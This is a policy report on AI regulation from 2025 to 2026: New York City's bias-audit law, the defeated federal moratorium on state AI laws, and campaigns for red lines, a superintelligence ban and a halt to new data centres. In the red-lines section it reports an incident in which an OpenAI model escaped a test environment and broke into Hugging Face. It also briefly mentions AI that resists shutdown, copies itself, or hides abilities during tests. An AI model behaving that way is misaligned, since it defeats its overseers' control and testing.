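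Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had taken those 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. The refusal matters because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and so have no reason to complain.

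Enforcement may now become stricter. Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department in early 2026, and his AI strategy emphasises using existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The mayor has given the department more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

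### Do weak audits protect harmful systems?

Critics fear that a weak audit is worse than none, because a company can use it to present a harmful product as safe. Whittaker made this point about facial recognition in 2020. New York's audits of hiring tools leave out age and disability, and Gerchick and colleagues point out that even some of the auditors say these audits are not full evaluations.

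The evidence from New York supports only part of the criticism. If employers had seen the audits as useful cover, more of them would have published one. Those who paid for an audit and hid it apparently saw it as a danger, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The law may have given more cover to the city, which could say that it regulated hiring software while doing little to check. Employers are also most willing to publish good results, so the public record makes these tools look fairer than they probably are.

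Auditors mostly accept that the regime is weak, but they blame its design. Their first complaint is that employers usually rent their tools from software vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the vendor's model or training data. The city placed the duties on employers because it has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit firm Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, also lists unreliable data and gaps in demographic coverage among the problems (*Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025*).

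Independence is harder to secure. Auditors must not have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Groves and colleagues found that people working in the field disagree widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Environmental regulation offers a possible remedy. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. New York could adopt most of these changes without a better way to measure bias.

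The third problem is that the penalties can be far smaller than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to break the audit law than to publish evidence against itself. Higher fines would help only if the city looked for violations. The city could also require employers to file every audit in a public register, or set a minimum ratio so that employers had to fix a tool with a bad score, not just disclose the score.

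### Outside tests of frontier models

Assessors of frontier models face similar difficulties and have even less access. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026). The tests concern security risks, so they are unlikely to reveal whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

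Collins (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* that the centre is also working with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. That could weaken a common reason for keeping auditors out. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which participants developed new attacks on AI agents, a more adversarial successor to the DEF CON test.

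Chowdhury herself told the Hindustan Times in February 2026 that the tools for testing AI are scientifically inadequate and that commitments to safety do not survive political or corporate change (Dasgupta 2026, *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*). She had experienced both kinds of change. Twitter dismissed most of her ethics team after Musk bought the company in 2022, and the report on the Arlington exercise remained unpublished after a change of president.

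## The proposed US moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years, including New York City's bias-audit law. Ethics organisations had earlier asked for moratoriums on police facial recognition and on new releases of GPT. They opposed this one because it would have halted regulation and left AI companies free to carry on.

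### What the House passed

House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to PolitiFact, the provision took up about 450 words in a bill of more than 1,000 pages. The House passed the package 215 to 214, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote twelve days later that she would have voted no if she had known the provision was there.

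Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text of the proposal. No state or local government could enforce any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The proposal defined an automated decision system as any process based on AI, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. New York City's hiring law defines the tools it covers in almost the same words.

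States could go on enforcing:

- laws that mainly remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits and purchasing
- general laws that treat AI like other technology doing a comparable job
- reasonable fees charged on equal terms
- provisions that carry criminal penalties.

The exemption for general laws was less secure than it looked because the text joined its conditions about a law's purpose, equal treatment and fees with "and". Under a literal reading, a general consumer law was exempt only if its main purpose was also to help AI spread. Supporters probably did not intend this, and *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) treated the exemptions as separate.

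Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. He thought the moratorium would probably override an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring and a Utah law that makes businesses disclose some uses of generative AI. He thought it might also override Maine's limits on facial surveillance by public officials, partly because that law also bars officials from contracting with outsiders to do the surveillance. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

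### The argument about a patchwork

Supporters argued mainly that AI companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. At a subcommittee hearing the day before the House vote, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). He said large companies could afford to deal with conflicting requirements, but start-ups would struggle.

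Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said a moratorium would give innovators "some breathing space". In 2024, his institute had proposed a "learning period" without new AI laws. He pointed out that the Democratic governors of Colorado and Connecticut also feared a patchwork of state laws, and that existing laws against deception and discrimination already applied to AI. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain taxes on the internet, as a precedent. Others, including Castro in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), emphasised competition with China.

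Some opponents of the moratorium accepted part of the argument for it. Haykel agreed that uniform rules would save small firms a lot of money. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but said that blocking those laws would give Congress one more reason not to act. Her colleague Frank Pallone objected that the Republicans had no national law ready to replace the state ones.

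The figure of 1,000 bills also overstates the burden, because most bills never become law. Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, testified that about half of the states' proposals concerned deepfakes, which matter little to a company selling hiring software. The tax precedent is weak too, because the 1998 Act ruled out particular kinds of tax, while the moratorium would have ruled out almost every substantive requirement specific to AI.

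Thierer's point about existing law was harder to answer, since a biased hiring tool can break civil rights law whether or not a state has an AI statute. Opponents replied that people cannot invoke those laws against a tool they don't know about. A coalition letter published as NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) argued that without transparency rules, state regulators often lacked the information about an AI system that they needed to enforce general laws against it. Kak added that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that some harms cannot be put right afterwards.

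The "breathing space" argument resembles the Algorithmic Justice League's case for halting police facial recognition. But the League's halt would have ended once lawmakers adopted safeguards, while the House moratorium would have lasted ten years whatever Congress did. Companies would have had little to gain from a federal law during that time.

### The opposition

Kak's first reaction to the proposal was "This is absurd", according to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*. She was the only one of four witnesses at the hearing to speak against it. She described software that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and a system in Michigan that had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud. State agencies ran both systems, so these examples are stronger evidence of harm from automated decisions than of states preventing it. Kak called the states' transparency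 rules and other measures "the floor, not the ceiling".

Most of the opposition came from outside AI ethics, as the main letters of May and June 2025 show.

| Date | Who signed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | State attorneys general | 40 |
| 19 May | Coalition led by the campaign group Demand Progress | about 140 organisations |
| 21 May | Coalition led by child-safety and youth groups | 77 organisations |
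| 3 June | State legislators | 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats, 1 independent |
| 12 June | Civil rights groups led by the Leadership Conference | more than 50 organisations |

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to stop the states from acting while Congress did nothing. Common Sense Media (2025), which rates films and apps for parents, helped lead the child-safety letter. Axios published the civil rights letter in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

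Only a handful of the organisations that signed the 19 May letter specialise in AI's effects on people, including DAIR and the research institute Data & Society. The other signatories include nurses' unions, school superintendents, Greenpeace and the Costume Designers Guild. AI Now, CAIDP and the Algorithmic Justice League did not sign, although CAIDP's Marc Rotenberg sent the House committee a separate letter.

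The signatories also included Encode, the youth organisation that had worked with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. The letter warned about unfair rents, discrimination and AI that could help someone make biological weapons. People who disagreed about a training pause could all support the letter because each wanted states to be free to regulate some aspect of AI.

### Broadband money and the Senate vote

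The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind by a simple majority, but its Byrd rule excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken that rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

| Version | Length | Pressure on states | Notable change |
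|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Exempted criminal penalties |
| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | Loss of broadband grants | Dropped the criminal exemption |
| Senate, 25 June | 10 years | Officially, a condition on a new $500 million fund | Renamed a "temporary pause" |
| Cruz and Blackburn, 29 June | 5 years | Condition on the new fund | Exempted some child-safety and artists' rights laws |

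Cruz said that only states asking for part of the new $500 million would have to comply. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disputed this. The 25 June text applied the condition to money available under "this section", which governed the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme. The government could also take back money it had already awarded to a state that broke the condition. Two days later, Cruz's side rewrote the text and resolved most of these objections.

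The last version was a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. It exempted such laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that the exemptions would probably fail to protect the laws they were written for and would cause much litigation. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

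### Who defeated it

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. On the last evening a reporter counted only three Republicans likely to vote against the moratorium, and Cruz still hoped to save it, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. With all 47 members of the Democratic side, that made 50 votes to remove it, one too few because an amendment fails on a tie. Once it was clear that more Republicans would defect, senators had little reason to stay with Cruz, who voted against his own proposal. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against removing it, was opposing every amendment on principle.

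Republicans therefore decided the outcome. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the moratorium's defeat to a campaign by conservatives, including governors, think tanks and the activist Mike Davis, who urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. President Trump never took a specific position on it, which also left Republicans free to oppose it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

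Advocacy groups still mattered. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how the groups warned states about the full $42 billion and then attacked the loophole in Blackburn's compromise. Demand Progress (2025) says its campaigns prompted more than 100,000 people to contact Congress, but it has an interest in reporting a high number and cannot show how many senators the messages persuaded.

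The arguments that persuaded Republicans were about broadband, children, musicians and states' rights. Kak's testimony was mostly about opaque decisions and the power of large companies, which appealed more to Democrats, who were already opposed. AI Now and DAIR gave the coalition expertise and well-documented cases, but the Senate would probably have rejected the moratorium without them, whereas the moratorium might well have passed without the governors and conservative activists. The coalition did beat powerful opponents. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

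### The later attempts

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, now with Trump's open backing. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced another coalition letter in November, and 36 attorneys general sent their own days later. The attempt failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the attempt's sponsors for again offering no meaningful federal standard in exchange.

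Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court stopped them. But small states might drop a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep their broadband money.

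In 2026, proposals in Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange for blocking state ones. Trahan, who had called the 2025 moratorium a giveaway to the technology industry, joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A coalition of 130 organisations objected to losing the state laws at all, calling states "the only enforcers" protecting the public, according to Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

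On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading laboratories to agree on a verifiable way to pace development (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not mention pre-emption, but said that an agreement between companies could not replace state, federal or international action. They conceded that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

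### The leaked Anthropic bill

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been showing to legislators. The bill would override some state AI laws, and critics did not find its federal rules rigorous.

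Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. The laboratories could pay these evaluators, much as employers pay for New York's hiring audits, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

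Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended the bill as a set of sensible policies it had promoted since June, but promised to revise the text after the backlash. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone further than intended (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

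### What local gains depend on

Ethics organisations have more to lose from pre-emption than most of the coalition, because their gains in American law are mostly local. Cities and states have adopted versions of a moratorium on facial recognition and a duty to audit hiring software, but Congress has passed neither. A small organisation can testify to a city council and see a vote within months. In Congress, party leaders can block a bill that has support from both parties. Trahan said they had done this to a privacy bill under pressure from technology companies.

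State and local laws can also be weakened or repealed, but this usually happens one law at a time. When Virginia relaxed its limits on police facial recognition, San Francisco's stayed in force. A broad federal override could disable hundreds of laws at once, though it might spare local limits on data centres because they regulate buildings rather than AI systems.

The federal offers of 2026 could also divide the coalition that won in 2025. A strong national law on frontier models might persuade groups worried about catastrophe to give up the state laws, since a single federal regulator could supervise the few companies involved. But that law would not help a job applicant in New York rejected by a biased screening tool. Congress could avoid this trade-off by overriding only state laws on frontier safety. In 2024 the House's bipartisan AI task force advised Congress to define the scope of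 any pre-emption precisely.

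## The calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

A federal deal on pre-emption could separate groups that fear catastrophe from groups that work on present harms, but between September 2025 and March 2026 people from both sides signed three appeals for outright bans. These were the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* and *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

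### What the three texts would forbid

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, launched the Global Call at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

A month later, the Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support. The declaration repeats this demand almost word for word ("Development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus"), but as only one of 33 principles.

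| | Global Call | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 22 September 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 |
| What would be forbidden | Uses and behaviours that governments still have to choose | Developing superintelligence | Developing superintelligence; AI designed to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; exploiting children |
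| Until when | Permanently | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | The same for superintelligence; no end date for the rest |
| Who would enforce it | The organisers suggest national regulators and an international inspection body | Nobody named | "Independent oversight", by nobody in particular |

Signatories of the October statement disagree about what they signed. One called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The proposed prohibition is a moratorium in form, because it would end when two conditions were met. It could last indefinitely, unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter.

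Nobody has the authority to declare those conditions met. Congress could have ended the Algorithmic Justice League's proposed halt on police facial recognition by passing a law, but no institution certifies a scientific consensus. Public support is just as hard to establish. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5%.

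### Who signed and who did not

The Global Call had more than 200 signatories at its launch and now has over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign at the launch, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out.

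Many of the organisations work on AI safety, such as the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Others are digital rights groups, including Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and the Center for Digital Democracy in the United States. AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and European Digital Rights are not on the list. But Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now, signed as an individual, as did Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP.

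An organisation that is absent from the Global Call may still support red lines. European Digital Rights led the campaign for them in the EU's AI Act, with a longer and more specific list than the Global Call has produced. DAIR's founder objected in 2023 to language about "powerful digital minds", and the same objection could apply to the Global Call's warning that AI could soon "far surpass human capabilities". This may explain DAIR's absence, but that is a guess based on an earlier dispute, and DAIR may simply have had other priorities.

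The declaration brought in more of the organisations concerned with present harms. CAIDP, PauseAI and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative design, all signed it. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, also names the consumer group Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's other co-founder, endorsed the declaration under her current affiliation, the Signal Foundation. By early December 2026 the online edition of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had the support of 313 organisations and 908 individuals, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

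Signing did not commit anyone to much. The PDF edition states that signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed even though he had announced a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attached its own statement. The institute supported the principles but warned against conceding that AI adoption is "inevitable", and it asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. DAIR had made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter.

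### What made the coalition possible

A ban on superintelligence is easy to support because the technology does not yet exist. No union member works on such a system and no charity relies on one, so these groups could sign without deciding how soon it might arrive. The 2023 letter, by contrast, asked companies to stop work they were already doing.

The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the declaration, combined the ban with demands that mattered to its partners. Chatbots would be tested before release, as drugs are, to find out whether they worsen suicidal thoughts. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Other principles oppose monopolies, bailouts and the industry's influence over its own regulation. The partners helped draft the text in several workshops and ratified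 it in New Orleans in January 2026.

These additions were at least as popular as the ban in a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration. Among those polled, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies held legally responsible for harm and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, the harm around which Buolamwini, Gebru and many others built their organisations. The principles also omit police surveillance and border control. The only reference to discriminatory outcomes is in the AFL-CIO institute's separate statement. The text therefore covers little of the work of organisations that focus on hiring software or predictive policing. The drafters may have left out racial bias to keep conservative signatories, though they have not said so.

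### Red lines and audits together

Many civil society groups want both bans and practical governance. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) reports a survey of 44 research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups, conducted after the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The organisers of an event beside the summit had condensed participants' proposals into ten measures. Each surveyed organisation ranked these, giving 10 points to its first choice, 9 to its second and so on. The table shows the average scores for seven of the measures.

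| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Mandatory independent audits of general-purpose AI | 6.52 |
| Plans for managing AI crises | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A stronger role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

The sample was small, and the anonymous respondents described themselves as civil society or academic bodies. They received the survey through the networks of its organisers, including The Future Society, which launched the Global Call seven months later. Averages also cannot show that the same organisations put both red lines and audits near the top.

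The wording of the red lines option probably helped it win. It covered "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations", so groups worried about police cameras and groups worried about runaway AI could both choose it.

Global Network Initiative's later *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) is better evidence that campaigners want both bans and safeguards. In it, five civil society coalitions asked the UN in July 2026 to support "prohibitions or moratoria" on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. They also asked for human rights impact assessments, independent verification and remedies for people harmed by AI.

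Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) proposes that governments regulate an AI system if better design or oversight can reduce its harm, and ban it if the harm is inherent in its purpose, since no safeguard is then enough. By this test, an audit is appropriate for a hiring tool with a low impact ratio, and a ban for a system built for social scoring.

Supporters of red lines disagree about where to draw them. Global Partners Digital lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate or exploit people. The Global Call's organisers say that six subjects came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Only manipulation is clearly on both lists, although the organisers give surveillance and social scoring as examples elsewhere.

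### Defining superintelligence in law

A legislature that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to define it, and the Future of Life Institute has published two definitions. In the statement, superintelligence can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in the press release for the statement, "most" tasks are enough. If a regulator listed 100 tasks and an AI system significantly outperformed every human on 70 of them, the system would be banned under the press release's definition but not under the statement's. The declaration does not define superintelligence.

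Another difficulty is that a ban on development has to apply before developers know what a model can do, which they find out by testing it after training. A law could use the amount of computation as a warning sign, as the 2023 letter's defenders suggested. But training methods improve, so a fixed limit would gradually let through more capable models.

Laws about particular behaviours are easier to write. The declaration would ban AI that copies itself or resists shutdown, and a regulator could test for both. The phrase "autonomously self-improve" is less clear, because developers already use AI to help build their next models, and a law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. The Global Call's organisers have since concentrated on self-improvement. In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments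 to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

Russell told Jeanmaire and colleagues that developers should have to show "with high confidence" that their systems will never behave in unacceptable ways. A law requiring this would not need an exact definition of superintelligence. However, there is not yet an accepted method for proving that a large language model will never do something, so a strict version could also ban models that people use every day.

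The organisers of the Global Call avoided the problem by not endorsing any particular red line. They give examples but leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. One example, a ban on AI that humans cannot immediately switch off, comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, which CAIDP had cited against OpenAI in 2023. Transformer noted that many of the same signatories had been more specific in 2024, when they called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and "sandbagging" (hiding abilities during tests). The vaguer text attracted more signatures, but it let governments praise red lines without accepting one.

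### Checking compliance

The World Economic Forum (2025) explains that red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours need different kinds of enforcement. A government can punish a forbidden use after it happens. Punishment may come too late when an AI system itself behaves dangerously, so developers may have to meet design requirements before releasing it.

The Global Call's organisers propose a treaty, national regulators with power to license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can check whether uranium is missing from a stockpile, but a finished AI model is a set of files that someone can copy while leaving the original in place. Inspectors would be more likely to detect a forbidden training run than forbidden copying, because training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre, which is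 hard to hide.

The organisers point to earlier treaties as evidence that rivals can cooperate. Their examples also show how much inspection matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

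Another of their examples is the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries adopted without the largest military powers. This is a weaker precedent for AI because the most capable models come from the United States and China. A treaty without those two countries could restrict what their companies sell abroad but not what they train at home.

Reports of accidents could supply some of the missing evidence. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends developing red lines together with incident monitoring, so that regulators can adjust the limits as they learn what goes wrong.

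### Does a ban advertise the companies?

Some critics think a campaign against superintelligence helps the companies that claim to be building it by treating their forecasts as credible. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that some people in the field regarded such warnings as exaggerated or even strategic. It cited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considered large language models overrated and called Dario Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of dangerous AI while building it.

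Russell's defence relies on the companies' own claims. The technology could cause human extinction "according to its developers", he said, so asking for safety measures was hardly unreasonable. If the developers are exaggerating and cannot build superintelligence, they lose little from a ban. This answers the complaint that a ban would be expensive, but not the complaint about free publicity. The declaration addresses the publicity complaint more directly by requiring companies to describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly.

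In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The incident makes it harder to argue that the danger is mostly marketing. It is an example of the loss of control that the Global Call's organisers want to prohibit, though it does not show that superintelligence is near.

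### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments have not met the Global Call's deadline. In early December 2026 there was no international agreement on red lines, let alone one with enforcement. The organisers' own timetable was more modest than the text they asked people to sign. They hoped that by the end of the year the UN General Assembly would consider a resolution, or a group of willing countries would start negotiating a treaty.

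They had also hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July, would produce a list of red lines. IISD reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named red lines there as one of four priorities. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the main themes of the official summary were unequal access to AI, human rights, children and international cooperation. The next dialogue is in May 2027.

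In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries to agree on red lines and complained, "where is the action?" That month, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The United States was the main obstacle, as Transformer had predicted a year earlier. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The United States did make a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents.

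Some red lines apply within a single jurisdiction. The EU's new ban on AI for child sexual abuse material matches one of the Global Call's examples. Internationally, Guterres in effect set a later date on 23 November, when he asked governments at a summit in Barbados to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, and CAIDP's *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical.

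## The campaign to halt new data centres

Many American counties can already refuse permission for a data centre, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need new laws and a way to check compliance. Data centres hold the computers that train and run AI models, as well as those that run much of the internet. In December 2025, AI Now, which had called the 2023 pause letter a distraction, published a guide to stopping data centre construction.

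### Why AI Now supports this halt

People who live near data centres complain about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. A campaign based on these complaints, unlike the 2023 letter, does not depend on forecasts of what future models will do. In the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), Kate Brennan and Alli Finn argue that technology companies are building for demand that may never appear. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI infrastructure will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

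Brennan and Finn also object to some of the uses of data centres. Amazon's data centres, for example, run services that Amazon sells to Palantir, a surveillance technology company that has worked for US immigration enforcement since 2011. Stopping construction would not end such uses, so the toolkit also recommends rules for AI itself, including bans on biometric surveillance and on software that landlords use to fix rents.

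Forty-four organisations, most of them environmental and community groups, endorsed the first edition. The others included Data & Society, the privacy group EPIC and TechTonic Justice, which works on AI's effects on low-income people. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League did not endorse it, so AI Now's position is not that of the whole field.

### What AI Now asks for

AI Now supports halts at every level of government and, where a halt is impossible, strict conditions. It advises towns and counties to ban new data centres or to pause approvals for at least 180 days while they write rules, and it supports statewide moratoriums. In early 2026 it added a call for a "time-bound" national moratorium on approving and building new data centres. The 44 organisations had not reviewed this addition.

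The toolkit is less consistent about state moratoriums. One summary ranks them seventh of nine state measures by likely effectiveness, behind repealing tax breaks and requiring transparency, but the chapter on states puts them first.

The fallback conditions rely on powers that local and state governments mostly have already.

| Lever | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Allows data centres only in heavy industrial areas, or limits their size | Groton, Connecticut, bans any over 12,500 square feet |
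| Permits | Make each project apply for approval, with conditions the operator must keep | Chandler, Arizona, lets no data centre operate without explicit approval |
| Water | Makes large users apply for a supply, which the city can refuse | Phoenix requires its largest users to meet 30% of demand with recycled or conserved water |
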